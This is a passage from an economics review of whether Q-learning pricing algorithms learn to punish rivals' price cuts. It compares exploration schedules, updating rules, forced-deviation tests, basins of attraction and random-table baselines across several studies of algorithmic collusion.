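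In the 2020 experiments, the average number of visits was about 4 at the fastest exploration decay, about 20 at the rate that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, and about 450 at the slowest. How much an agent learns from these visits also depends on the learning rate $\alpha$. The last three columns show the share of an entry that still comes from its arbitrary starting value.

| Exploration decay $\beta$ | Random visits per entry | $\alpha=0.025$ | $\alpha=0.15$ | $\alpha=0.25$ |
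|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | about 4 | 90% | 52% | 32% |
| $4\times10^{-6}$ | about 20 | 60% | 4% | 0.3% |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | about 450 | below 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Calvano and colleagues consider four visits barely enough for decent learning. An agent tests a single cut from its usual prices more than four times, because this takes only one random choice. The number of visits matters most for unusual situations, including those that follow a cut, where the agent would have to learn how to retaliate or whether to cut again.

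The average profit gain was at least 0.70 throughout, but the agents played best replies to each other much more often when they explored more. They seldom did so when exploration decayed fastest, but did so in about half of sessions in the main case and more often still with slower decay. Even where this was rare, the average loss from not playing a best reply never exceeded 1.2 percent of profit. The frequency also varied with the final price pattern. In the main case, both agents played a best reply in 67 percent of sessions with constant prices, 29 percent of those with two-period cycles and 2.5 percent of those with longer cycles.

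Profits were almost unrelated to whether the agents played best replies. The correlation was 0.12 across the combinations of learning rate and exploration decay. In the main case, sessions with best replies had an average profit gain of 0.854, against 0.849 for all sessions. If high prices came only from a failure to optimise, the sessions without that failure should have had lower prices. This is good evidence for Calvano and colleagues' view, provided that their test finds the best reply. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a profitable deviation in all but one of 1,024 pairs when they allowed deviations lasting more than one period.

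Den Boer and colleagues tested more directly how exploration affects punishment. In the two-price market, they varied exploration decay and counted how many of 1,000 runs ended with both agents playing win-stay lose-shift or both playing grim trigger. The numbers of visits in the table come from Calvano and colleagues' formula.

| Exploration decay $\beta$ | Random visits per entry | Period when win-stay lose-shift becomes an equilibrium | Runs ending in a punishing pair |
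|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 1 | 123 | 1% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 10 | 1,231 | 16% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 100 | 12,309 | 46% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 1,000 | 123,086 | 54% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 10,000 | 1,230,860 | 55% |

With little exploration, agents almost never learned to punish. Slowing the decay of exploration helped a lot at first and then hardly at all, and even with the most extensive exploration, a little under half of runs ended without learned punishment. Den Boer and colleagues also tried skipping the nearly random early phase by starting exploration at 0.292, the level below which win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium. The share of runs ending in that strategy fell from 41 to about 36 percent, so the early phase is useful even though the strategy cannot be an equilibrium during it.

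### Updating only the price that was charged

Agents can settle on high prices even in markets where punishment cannot be the explanation, which suggests a failure to learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, simulated two firms that sell identical products at a cost of 2 per unit. Customers buy one unit in total, from the cheaper firm, as long as its price is no higher than 10. The agents choose among 100 prices and give no weight to future profits, so a threat of later retaliation cannot influence them. With asynchronous updating, in which each agent updates only the entry for the price it just charged, they settled on prices far above cost. With synchronous updating, in which each agent also updates the entries for the prices it did not charge, using the profit those prices would have earned, prices quickly fell to just above cost.

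For example, suppose both firms charge 8 and share the market equally, so each earns 3. A firm that cut its price to 7.90 would serve the whole market and earn 5.90. Under asynchronous updating, the entry for 7.90 does not change while the firm charges 8. If the firm last tried 7.90 when its rival was cheaper, it sold nothing, and the entry may have fallen below 3. Each period at 8 then confirms the estimate of 3, and both firms keep charging 8. Under synchronous updating, the firm calculates every period that 7.90 would have earned 5.90. It soon cuts its price, its rival does the same, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost.

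Chica and colleagues trace the study of this problem to Michael Rothschild, who showed in 1974 that a seller who learns about demand only by charging prices may settle permanently on the wrong price, even if the seller experiments optimally.

In Asker and colleagues' simulations, letting agents make random choices for twice as long as the original agents had needed to settle lowered prices only a little. Prices fell much more when the agents were programmed to use the fact that demand falls as price rises. If a firm sells nothing at 8, it would also have sold nothing at 9, so its agent can lower its estimates for all the higher prices at once. An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022), also reports that simple economic reasoning of this sort changes prices substantially. More competition helped too, and with five firms, short-sighted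 agents showed little tendency to price above the competitive level.

According to Chica and colleagues, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin similarly attribute seemingly collusive prices among Q-learners to imperfect exploration, not to the sophistication of the algorithms. Conjeaud adds that high prices disappear in Abada and Lambin's simulations once the agents explore enough, as they do in the theory of correlated errors discussed below.

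These results matter for the punishment debate because Calvano and colleagues' agents also update one entry at a time. Their exploration fades as their strategies settle, so late in training neither agent can thoroughly test what would happen if it kept undercutting its rival's final strategy. Synchronous updating gives agents better information about untried prices and leaves their ability to punish intact, so it should not remove high prices if they rested on punishment alone.

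Asker and colleagues ran this comparison with patient agents that remembered the previous period's prices. Synchronous updating lowered prices significantly but not to the Nash level. Asker and colleagues attribute part of the remaining difference to lower future profits after a price cut, as in a trigger strategy. They also compared these agents with agents that could not condition on past prices, and concluded that much of the gap between final prices and the Nash price had nothing to do with punishment. The failure-to-learn position is therefore stronger as a claim about how much of the price increase is due to punishment than as a claim that patient agents learn no punishment at all.

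### Random exploration and optimistic starting values

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, replied that Asker and colleagues' agents priced high because of how they explored. Those agents began with very high estimates of what every price would earn. Each price an agent tried earned less than estimated, so the agent moved on to another, and it stopped when the best remaining estimate matched what it was earning. This method, called optimistic initialisation, makes an agent explore without random choices, but the agent may permanently abandon a good price after trying it at a bad moment.

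In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) compared the two ways of exploring in one market. Two firms sell identical products that cost 1 each to make, customers pay up to 2, and the agents choose among fifteen prices. One group of agents started with estimates above any profit they could earn and made no random choices. The other used the standard starting table and random exploration that faded over time.

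| Agents | Optimistic starting values | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Well above cost | About 1.07, the lowest price above cost |
| One period of memory, very impatient | High | Competitive |
| One period of memory, patient | High | High, with over 80% of monopoly profit |

Calvano and colleagues call high prices genuine collusion if a reward-punishment scheme sustains them, and spurious if the agents are merely missing chances to earn more. Optimistic agents priced high even when they had no memory or no patience, so their high prices were spurious in those cases. Randomly exploring agents priced high only when they had the memory to punish and enough patience to care about being punished. Calvano and colleagues also consider Waltman and Kaymak's puzzling results spurious, because those agents explored at random but their exploration faded too quickly for them to learn.

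The reply shows that updating one entry at a time does not by itself lead to high prices. It does not fully contradict Asker and colleagues, who used optimistic starting values and added random choices for a limited time. When Calvano and colleagues mixed the two methods, prices also came closer to cost as they gave random exploration more weight.

The evidence is less secure for the agents with memory, whose prices are the ones in dispute. The 2023 paper gives a single exploration decay of $4\times10^{-4}$, 100 times the rate in the main 2020 case. An agent without memory still tries each price about 170 times at random. If the same rate applied to the agents with memory, random choice would have visited each of their entries only about 0.2 times on average, far below the four visits that Calvano and colleagues had earlier called barely enough. Their estimates for unusual situations would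 then have come mostly from their starting values.

Those starting values themselves encourage exploration. In the standard logit market, the best price against a random rival earns about 0.315 per period, but a firm earns only 0.223 when both charge the Nash price. As in the two-price calculation, an agent that prices competitively earns less than its starting values imply, so it tries other prices, much as an optimistic agent does. In the main 2020 case, twenty random visits per entry largely remove this effect, but with few visits, random and optimistic exploration are no longer clearly distinct.

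In 2020, Calvano and colleagues tested other starting tables in the logit market. They tried values that would be correct against a rival that always charged the Nash price, or against one that played grim trigger. Average profit gains were lowest with these two tables but still well above 0.70. With very high starting values and no random exploration, the agents colluded almost perfectly. The main result therefore does not depend on one starting table. However, the high prices in the run without exploration are not evidence of punishment, because the later paper shows that optimistic starting values can produce high prices without it.

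### How two agents' errors become linked

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how agents can keep returning to high prices even if they never stop exploring. Their agents have no memory and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players has 2 dollars and can keep them or put them in a shared pool, which grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 and is then divided equally. When $g$ is 1.8, the payoffs are:

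| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (invest) | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Defect (keep) | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Defecting always yields a higher payoff, yet the simulated agents cooperated most of the time. If each agent explores in 10 percent of periods and then picks either action with equal chance, it takes the action it currently rates lower in 5 percent of periods.

1. While both agents prefer to cooperate, each updates its estimate for cooperating in 95 percent of periods. That estimate stays close to the payoff from joint cooperation.
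2. In the other 5 percent of periods, an agent defects and usually earns 3.8. Its estimate for defecting rises slowly and eventually overtakes its estimate for cooperating.
3. The agent begins to defect regularly. Its rival now earns only 1.8 from cooperating, so the rival soon defects too.
4. Both agents now earn 2 in most periods, and their estimates for defecting fall quickly. They seldom try cooperating, so their estimates for it still reflect the time when both cooperated.
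5. In both agents, the estimate for defecting falls below the estimate for cooperating at nearly the same time. Both go back to cooperating.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but their estimates become linked because each agent's payoff depends on what both do. Each learns about cooperating mainly while the other cooperates, and about defecting mainly while the other defects. In effect, it compares the payoff from mutual cooperation (3.6) with the payoff from mutual defection (2), when it should compare 3.6 with the payoff from defecting while the other cooperates (3.8). Neither agent can threaten the other, because neither remembers anything about the other's behaviour.

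The difference in speed between steps 2 and 4 keeps cooperation going. Banchio and Mantegazza approximate the learning process by assuming that the agents make many very small updates. With the numbers above and the same estimates for both agents, the estimate for defecting falls about 130 times as fast in step 4 as it rises in step 2. Their formula then implies that the agents prefer to cooperate about 99 percent of the time.

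Enough exploration breaks the link, because the agents then keep testing each action while the other is doing something else. In the same approximation, agents end up defecting from any starting point if their exploration rate is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

This threshold is 0.67 when $g$ is 1.8 and 0.18 when $g$ is 1.2, so coupling is much more robust when cooperation is valuable. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza also prove that agents avoid the problem if they update every action's estimate at the same speed. In step 4, such agents would quickly learn that cooperating with a defector earns only 1.8. Their proof is the theoretical counterpart of Asker and colleagues' result for synchronous updating.

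Coupling also requires the agents to change their actions together. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), memoryless agents do not always change their prices in the same period. One agent may return to a high price while the other's price is still low, in which case the first loses money and abandons the high price. With no simultaneous price changes, the collusion index was close to its competitive level. The paper also shows that the index needs careful interpretation, because as exploration increases, the index first falls as the agents learn less collusive strategies, then rises because random choices are often high prices.

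In principle, coupling could also leave agents at high prices after exploration has faded. If random choices stop while both agents are cooperating, step 2 no longer happens, and neither agent can correct its estimate for defecting. But the memoryless agents in the 2020 market, which updated one entry at a time and explored at random, ended close to the Nash price. Coupling could therefore keep prices high without punishment, but other evidence is needed to determine whether it did so among the agents with memory.

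### Finer price lists

If a lack of experience limits the agents, giving them more prices to learn about should change the result. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by dividing the same price range into more steps while keeping training at two million periods. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents on each set of prices.

| Available prices | Entries in each agent's table | Periods of training per entry | Average price index |
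|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 million | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8 million | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the decline to what they call a visitation funnel. As exploration fades, the agents spend more of their time in the few situations around their usual prices. Entries for other situations keep their starting values or reflect only a few visits. A longer price list spreads the same exploration over more situations, so the agents have less chance to learn how to return to high prices after leaving them. As exploration fades, the agents also lose the experience from which they could learn that a deviation is profitable.

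The funnel convincingly explains where experience goes, but the falling index does not settle whether agents learn to punish. Learning to punish also requires experience of unusual situations, so a longer list of prices should weaken punishment too. The result also counts against the simplest failure-to-learn account, in which ignorance of undercutting is enough to make prices high. Agents with 200 prices know even less about undercutting than agents with fifteen, yet they charge less.

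With 100 or 200 prices, the agents had probably learned too little to move far from their starting values. The index barely differed between pairs, with a standard deviation below 0.003. If the agents started with the same kind of table as in 2020, they initially favoured the best price against a random rival, which is about 1.58 and has an index of 0.23 to 0.24. The pairs ended almost exactly there, so we can learn little from their prices about either punishment or undercutting.

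Calvano and colleagues had obtained a very different result with 100 prices, an average profit gain of 0.70. Part of the difference comes from the choice of scale, but a large gap remains on either scale. If both firms hold a steady price, a profit gain of 0.70 corresponds to a price index of about 0.50, and an index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.37.

Training length is the most likely reason for it. Calvano and colleagues ran each session until both strategies settled or a billion periods had passed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million periods and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods. Their agents with 100 prices had time for only two updates per entry.

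But more time does not necessarily mean that the 2020 agents learned to punish. Calvano and colleagues kept exploration decay the same for the longer list and noted that equally good learning would have required more experimentation. By their formula, random choices visited each of the table's million entries only 0.08 times on average. Most further learning must have come from greedy choices, as agents dropped prices that earned less than the table predicted and switched to prices they had not tried. The starting table valued the best price at about 0.315 per period, and two firms charging the same price each earn that much only at about 1.74 or above. Agents could therefore have moved to high prices without any punishment, simply because lower prices earned less than predicted. Running the longer lists until strategies settle, with exploration increased to match the size of the table, would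 separate this effect from learned punishment.

### When firms choose how much to explore

In nearly all of these experiments, the researcher chooses one exploration schedule for both agents. A firm that set up its own program would choose the schedule that earned it the most, given its rival's choice.

Conjeaud simulated this choice for memoryless agents in a logit market with fifteen prices. Each agent could choose from 40 constant exploration rates, and Conjeaud ran each of the 1,600 combinations 50 times for two million periods. In one equilibrium, neither agent explores at all. In another, both explore more than would maximise their joint profit. Conjeaud's simulations of the prisoner's dilemma suggest that they do so because the agent that explores more learns sooner that defecting pays, and profits from its rival until the rival catches up. But if it explores too much, the periods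 of joint cooperation disappear and it has nothing left to exploit. Competition over exploration therefore lowers profits but leaves them above the Nash level. With more players, each has less effect on overall cooperation, and profits fall further.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) is more sceptical of the standard design. It finds that fading exploration is not a best response when each firm chooses its own learning settings. The only symmetric equilibrium without randomised choices has constant settings and leads to noisy prices only slightly above the competitive level. The paper therefore argues that the high prices obtained with fading exploration are not tacit collusion, because a firm acting in its own interest would not choose that schedule.

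This objection concerns the realism of the experiments more than the claim that their agents learned to punish, since a pair can learn a working punishment under an exploration schedule that neither firm would have chosen. But it matters for whether punishment would arise outside the laboratory, because agents learn to punish only if their rivals become predictable. In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues found that keeping exploration at a constant rate could greatly reduce the number of punishing pairs, even when the rate was low enough for win-stay lose-shift to be an equilibrium. A firm that kept exploring for its own benefit could thus prevent its rival from learning a punishment that would have kept both firms' prices high.

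## Forcing a deviation and watching the response

Once a pair of agents has settled and stopped exploring, neither leaves its usual prices, so nobody can see how one would respond if the other did. Researchers therefore force a deviation. They make one agent cut its price for a short time and record what both agents do next. Most claims that pricing agents have learned to punish rest on this test, which Calvano and colleagues run as follows:

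1. Freeze both agents' policies.
2. Start from the prices on which the pair has settled.
3. Override one agent's price for a single period. The usual choice is the price that would earn it the most in that period. The rival has not yet seen the cut, so it charges its usual price.
4. From the next period on, let both agents follow their own policies again.
5. Add up the deviating agent's discounted profits and compare them with what it would have earned without the intervention.

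If a pair has settled on a cycle of prices, they repeat the test from every point in the cycle and average the results.

In the following invented example, both agents usually charge 1.78, and prices take four periods to recover from the cut.

| Period | Deviating agent's price | Rival's price | Deviating agent's profit | Change from usual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 | 0 |
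| 1 (forced cut) | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.353 | +0.031 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.250 | −0.072 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.279 | −0.043 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.304 | −0.018 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 | 0 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, the later losses total about 0.123. The cut therefore leaves the agent about 0.09 worse off overall and is unprofitable under the test.

The result depends on step 4, in which the deviating agent returns to its old policy. The test therefore compares one particular deviation, a single price cut, with no deviation. An agent that could also choose its later prices might do better.

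### What happens after a forced cut

Calvano and colleagues' headline figure in their 2020 paper is that more than 95 percent of forced price cuts were unprofitable, but summary tables in the online appendix give between 92 and 94 percent for the same market. Prices usually took five to seven periods to recover, and a forced cut lowered the deviating agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average. They also forced one agent to charge the Nash price for five periods in a row, and prices followed a similar path once that agent could set its own price again.

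Repeating the one-period test for every possible price cut showed that the size of the cut made almost no difference to the response. When both agents had been charging 1.78, the rival's next price averaged about 1.54, whether the forced price was 1.43 or 1.74. The deviating agent's own next price averaged between 1.55 and 1.58, so it raised its price after a large cut and lowered it further after a small one. The starting price also mattered little. Pairs that had settled on prices between 1.62 and 1.97 fell to about 1.5 to 1.6.

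Den Boer and colleagues object that these results are averages. The average path could dip and recover even if, in many sessions, prices zigzag or the rival doesn't react. They recommend defining a reward-punishment scheme formally and counting the sessions that meet the definition.

The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso partly meets this objection because it reports how many pairs showed each result. They trained 1,024 pairs in the standard market, froze their policies, and applied every test to those same policies. After a forced cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.30 from a usual price of 1.775. Both prices returned to their earlier level or cycle in 1,006 pairs, after 4.7 periods on average. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. On average, the deviating agent gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards, a net loss of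 about 3 percent of the discounted profit from a steady price of 1.775.

They also trained five pairs until their strategies stopped changing, as in 2020, in case the fixed training time had affected the results. In all five, prices followed the same pattern and the cut was unprofitable.

The two sides agree on what happens after a forced price cut. They disagree on whether the rival's lower price is a learned punishment that sustains the high prices, or whether the pair passes through low prices after any disturbance before returning to high ones.

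### Prices that fall below the forced cut

Calvano and colleagues' best evidence for punishment is the response to small price cuts. When both agents charge 1.78 and the researchers force one to cut to 1.74, both charge about 1.55 in the next period. They call this overshooting. If the system were stable and simply returned to its earlier prices after a disturbance, the price would move from 1.74 back towards 1.78, whereas a punishment would first move prices further away.

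They also point out that the deviating agent lowers its own price at once, even though its rival was still charging 1.78 in the previous period, and infer that it anticipates the rival's response. This part of the pattern is weaker evidence, because Courthoud's agents also lowered their prices further after a forced cut in a market where the rival could not see the cut and never responded. In the standard market, the rival's price does fall.

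The overshooting argument rules out a smooth return to rest, but frozen policies need not behave smoothly. Each agent's table stores a separate choice for each of the 225 states, so the choice after prices of 1.74 and 1.78 need not resemble the choice after 1.78 and 1.78. Even a table filled with random numbers would produce some overshooting. After a small cut to 1.74, the rival would be equally likely to choose any of the fifteen prices, which average 1.70, and eight of them are below 1.74.

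A fall to 1.55 is much deeper than that, so training must have contributed to it. Training may have taught the agents to punish, or the low prices may be left over from early training, when the best price was about 1.58 in every state, and persist because agents rarely revisit unusual states later. If they are left over, a disturbance of any size would send both agents to roughly the same low prices, which is the pattern in the 2020 results.

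The average strategy also fits this account. For pairs that settled at 1.78, Calvano and colleagues averaged the agents' choices in each state and found a spike at the usual prices, much lower prices elsewhere, and no other recognisable pattern. But a rule that punishes every departure from the usual prices would produce the same pattern.

Results with three firms tell against the leftover account. When Calvano and colleagues gave three agents more exploration and a lower learning rate, the average profit gain rose from 0.64 to 0.75, and the response to a forced cut changed too:

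| Three firms | Standard settings | More exploration, lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in rivals' prices | 8% | 15% |
| Periods until prices recover | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Cuts that are unprofitable | 88% | 91% |

The first response became almost twice as strong with more thorough learning, which should have made the low prices less common if they were left over from early training. Part of the increase comes from higher starting prices. By the demand formula, the two profit gains correspond to steady prices of about 1.66 and 1.73. If rivals had dropped to the same price in both cases, the fall would have grown from 8 to about 11 percent, but it grew to 15 percent. The rest of the increase suggests that agents with more experience learned a sharper response.

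The recovery also became shorter, so a long period of low prices does not necessarily indicate severe punishment. In the standard experiments, prices took 5.7 periods to recover with two firms, 11.7 with three and 18.4 with four, but poorly trained agents with very large tables might just take longer to raise prices again.

Harsher responses also tend to accompany higher profits. Across the 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration decay, the average percentage fall in the rival's price correlated with the profit gain at 0.76. Calvano and colleagues see this as a further sign of genuine collusion, since sustaining a higher price requires a stronger threat.

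But some correlation would arise even if the response had nothing to do with sustaining prices. If a disturbed pair's price always falls to about 1.55, the fall is 7 percent for a pair that usually charges 1.66 and 18 percent for one that usually charges 1.89. The second pair also earns more because its usual price is higher. Measuring the level to which rivals' prices fall, instead of the percentage drop, would remove this effect.

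### Price wars after price increases

A forced price increase distinguishes between the two accounts better, because raising the price is usually unprofitable even without punishment and so doesn't need to be deterred. Suppose both agents charge 1.775 and one raises its price to 1.925 for one period. Its profit falls from 0.322 to 0.260, and its rival's rises to 0.396.

Epivent and Lambin (2024) found in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* that price increases provoke aggressive price wars. The audit repeated this test by forcing one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival lowered its price, to about 1.51 on average, and both prices then returned to their usual level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the response does not show whether the deviating agent raised or cut its price.

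That is slightly too strong, because the rival's price fell by about 0.27 after an increase and 0.30 after a cut, and it fell in somewhat fewer pairs after an increase. Calvano and colleagues' average strategies also respond more mildly to increases. Still, the difference is small, and an agent that started price wars only when undercut would not start one after its rival raised its price and lost customers to it.

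However, a genuine punishment rule can also start a price war after a price increase. Under win-stay lose-shift, a firm sets a low price whenever the two firms' last prices differed, whether its rival priced too low or too high. A pair of firms that extended this rule to fifteen prices would start a price war after an increase and still make undercutting unprofitable. The war after an increase would cost them nothing in normal play, because neither firm would ever raise its price.

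Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's definition of punishment allows for such a response, and Epivent and Lambin describe the behaviour as admissible in equilibrium. The result therefore does not disprove punishment, but it shows that the agents have not learned a rule specifically about undercutting. It also makes the comparison with human cartels less apt because, according to the audit, there is no documented case of human colluders starting a price war against a firm that raised its price.

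Another of Epivent and Lambin's findings does more to undermine the inference that price wars explain high prices. Some of their algorithms settled on outcomes worse than Nash and punished deviations from those too. Both firms would earn more if both abandoned such an arrangement. Repeated-game theory allows this equilibrium as long as a firm leaving alone would earn even less, but no firm would want it. Agents can therefore learn to punish deviations from whatever prices they happen to settle on, so finding punishment around high prices is not enough to show that it raised them.

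Upward shocks also produce overshooting. After a shock to 1.925, a smooth return would bring the price down to 1.775 and no lower, but the rival's price first falls to about 1.51. This confirms Calvano and colleagues' point that the pairs do not return smoothly to rest. But because overshooting also occurs when there is no profitable deviation to punish, it is weaker evidence of deterrence.

### A pair that passes the test without being in equilibrium

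Den Boer and colleagues use an example from the two-price market to show that the pattern, even in a single pair, does not establish that the two strategies form an equilibrium. The table compares the two firms' strategies with win-stay lose-shift.

| Last period (own price, rival's price) | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | High | High |
| High, low | High | Low | Low |
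| Low, high | Low | High | Low |
| Low, low | High | High | High |

Suppose both firms are pricing high and a researcher forces firm 1 to price low for one period. In the next period, firm 2 prices low because it was undercut, and firm 1 prices low because its strategy is to do so after undercutting its rival. Both then return to the high price.

Two firms using win-stay lose-shift would produce the same prices, so the deviation loses money here too at any discount factor above about 0.27. But this pair is not in equilibrium, because firm 1 never responds when firm 2 undercuts it. Firm 2 could price low forever and earn 0.3679 per period, 9 percent more than it earns now.

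The example shows that this price pattern does not imply a collusive equilibrium. It is less effective against the claim that a firm has learned to punish, because firm 2 responds to being undercut in a way that makes undercutting unprofitable for firm 1. Firm 1 has no matching threat to deter firm 2 from undercutting.

Forcing the other firm to deviate would reveal the gap at once. If firm 2 prices low for one period, firm 1 keeps its price high, and firm 2 gains 0.0304. In this small market, testing both firms would be enough to show that neither has a profitable deviation from the high price. If each firm prices low after being undercut, every period in which a firm earns 0.3679 is followed by one in which it earns at most 0.2229. At a discount factor of 0.95, no sequence of undercuts can then beat earning 0.3375 every period.

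With fifteen prices, a firm has many more cuts to choose from and can make several in a row, so passing the test for both firms no longer rules out a profitable deviation. Frick ran the test on both agents in every pair and also tried other one-period deviations, none of which earned more on average than the standard one. These tests don't cover deviations lasting several periods, which the audit found were often profitable. Den Boer and colleagues recommend studying permanent price increases and decreases alongside one-period cuts.

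They constructed the pair in their counterexample, so it does not show how often training produces such pairs. They also do not report how many of the non-equilibrium pairs in their own simulations would have passed the forced-deviation test.

### Every starting point leads to the same prices

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's central objection concerns how prices recover after a forced cut. With learning and exploration switched off, the last two prices determine the next two. Under a pair of frozen policies, each of the 225 states therefore leads to exactly one next state, which may be itself. From any starting point, the pair must eventually repeat a state, after which it stays at one pair of prices or in one cycle. The states that lead to the same final prices form a basin of attraction.

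In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, one basin contained all 225 states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that such a pair will return to its usual prices after a cut, an increase or any other disturbance, because every state leads back to those prices. They call the return overdetermined, and in their view it gives no reason to believe that the agents recognised a deviation and punished it.

The 2020 paper had reported nearly the same result. In 92 percent of sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from every possible state, and in 98 percent, fewer than three states led elsewhere. Calvano and colleagues took this as evidence of robust cooperation, because the agents resumed cooperating even after both had deviated at once. They argue that the agents had to learn to recover, because random exploration constantly disrupts cooperation during training and a pair that could not recover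 would not keep its high prices for long.

They also mapped all the routes that prices took in one session. From almost any starting point, prices first moved to a region where both agents priced low, then climbed together to the usual level. The average route was six periods long and the longest was eighteen. Across sessions, many routes passed through the same few states, and the top five accounted for more than half of the total on a standard measure of how many routes pass through each state.

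A single basin fixes the destination but not the route, and the route is what makes a price cut unprofitable. Two pairs could both return to 1.78 from every state, one by way of several periods at 1.54 and the other immediately. Only the first would deter undercutting. The two-price market has small enough strategies to check this completely:

| Strategies | Prices recover after an undercut? | Basins of attraction | Which firms lose by undercutting once? |
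|---|---|---|---|
| Both win-stay lose-shift | Yes | 1 | Both |
| Both grim trigger | No | 2 | Both |
| Den Boer and colleagues' example | Yes | 1 | Firm 1 |
| Both always high | Yes | 1 | Neither |

Two firms playing win-stay lose-shift have a single basin that covers the entire market, yet their strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium in which undercutting is unprofitable. Two grim-trigger firms also deter undercutting, but their prices never recover. So recovery is neither necessary nor sufficient for punishment. Given the audit's finding, recovery can't count as evidence for punishment, but the finding isn't evidence against punishment either.

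### Comparisons with hand-built rules and random tables

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two clear punishment rules that fit in a table of 225 choices, so the table's simplicity does not explain why the agents lacked one. Under the reactive rule, an agent charges the Nash price whenever its rival's last price was below a threshold, and a cooperative price otherwise. The grim rule starts the same way, but once an agent has charged the Nash price, it keeps charging it. The agent can tell from its own last price that a punishment has begun.

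They tested both rules against a scripted rival that cooperated, charged the lowest available price for five periods and then cooperated again. The reactive agent charged the Nash price for exactly five periods, and the grim agent never stopped charging it. Plotted across all 225 states, these rules form clean bands of high and low prices, whereas the learned policies look like scattered dots. The learned responses to a rival's price also correlate only weakly with the most profitable one-period response (average rank correlation 0.18).

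The exercise shows that the table can represent a punishment rule. The learned tables may still contain one, because an effective punishment need not look like either of the hand-built rules. If two reactive agents played each other, a single undercut would set off the same endless alternation as between two tit-for-tat players. Win-stay lose-shift avoids this, but it depends on whether both prices matched, so it would not form simple bands based on the rival's price. A low correlation with the most profitable one-period response is also consistent with punishment, since punishing often means charging a different price.

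The comparison with random tables is more informative. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random values from the same range as those in the trained tables and applied the same test to them.

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Forced deviations followed by an exact return | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
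| Average number of final prices or cycles per pair | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Returns that end at a price index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Untrained agents returned to their earlier prices in about seven out of ten trials, so the fact that prices usually recover is little evidence of learning. Training made recovery faster and almost certain, and it raised the prices to which pairs returned. But faster recovery does not strengthen a punishment, because a firm that has undercut its rival loses less if prices are low for five periods than if they are equally low for fourteen.

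The audit does not report how far prices fell in random pairs, or how often a forced cut was unprofitable for them, so it only partly answers the overshooting argument. Random tables would produce some overshooting, but prices in trained pairs fell to about 1.55, which is further than they would fall by chance. The upward shocks show that the agents also make this larger response when nobody has undercut them.

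The missing profit figures matter because random pricing after a cut can be enough to make the cut unprofitable. Suppose a pair has settled at 1.78, and after any disturbance both agents price at random until they happen to return to that price. The deviating agent gains about 0.031 from the best cut, but earns an average of 0.280 in each random period, about 0.042 less than usual. After discounting, a single random period costs it about 0.040, which is more than the gain. A pair with a high usual price and no organised response could therefore pass the profitability test on average.

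Trained pairs respond more harshly than that. When both agents charge 1.55, each earns about 0.254, and prices then take several periods to recover. But disorder would also be enough to deter a one-period cut, so the fact that 92 to 95 percent of cuts were unprofitable does not by itself show that the agents learned a response suited to deterring undercutting.

Comparing entire price paths would make better use of the test than counting recoveries. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* records how Q-learners react to price cuts before and after training and measures how similar the price paths are, allowing for reactions that unfold at different speeds. It then clusters similar reactions to detect punishment-like patterns automatically. These patterns became more common as the two firms changed prices simultaneously more often. They were robust to differences in timing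 when agents could see their rival's current price, but not when agents saw only the rival's average price since their own last change.

This comparison can show how learned reactions differ from those of untrained agents, including in how far prices fall, but it cannot tell a learned punishment from another learned reaction with the same shape. Repeating it with price increases as well as cuts, and recording the profit lost along each path, would show how much of the response depends on being undercut and how much would follow any disturbance.

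## Checking whether a cleverer deviation would pay

In the forced-deviation test, the deviating agent returns to its old rule after the price cut. A cut that loses money in the test can therefore still be profitable if the agent follows it with better prices. Deterrence has to hold against every deviation a firm could make. Bertrand and colleagues likewise use the stronger sense of cooperation only for retaliation that is "robust to unilateral deviations".

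A researcher has to find each agent's most profitable deviation and compare its profit with what the agent would earn by keeping to the usual prices. The difference is the agent's best-response gain. If it is zero for both agents, neither can earn more by deviating.

### Solving for the best reply to a frozen rival

There are too many possible deviations to try them all. An agent with fifteen prices and 225 states has $15^{225}$ possible rules, a number with 265 digits. Den Boer and colleagues could check every pair of strategies in the two-price market, but they report that with fifteen prices the number of pairs has 530 digits.

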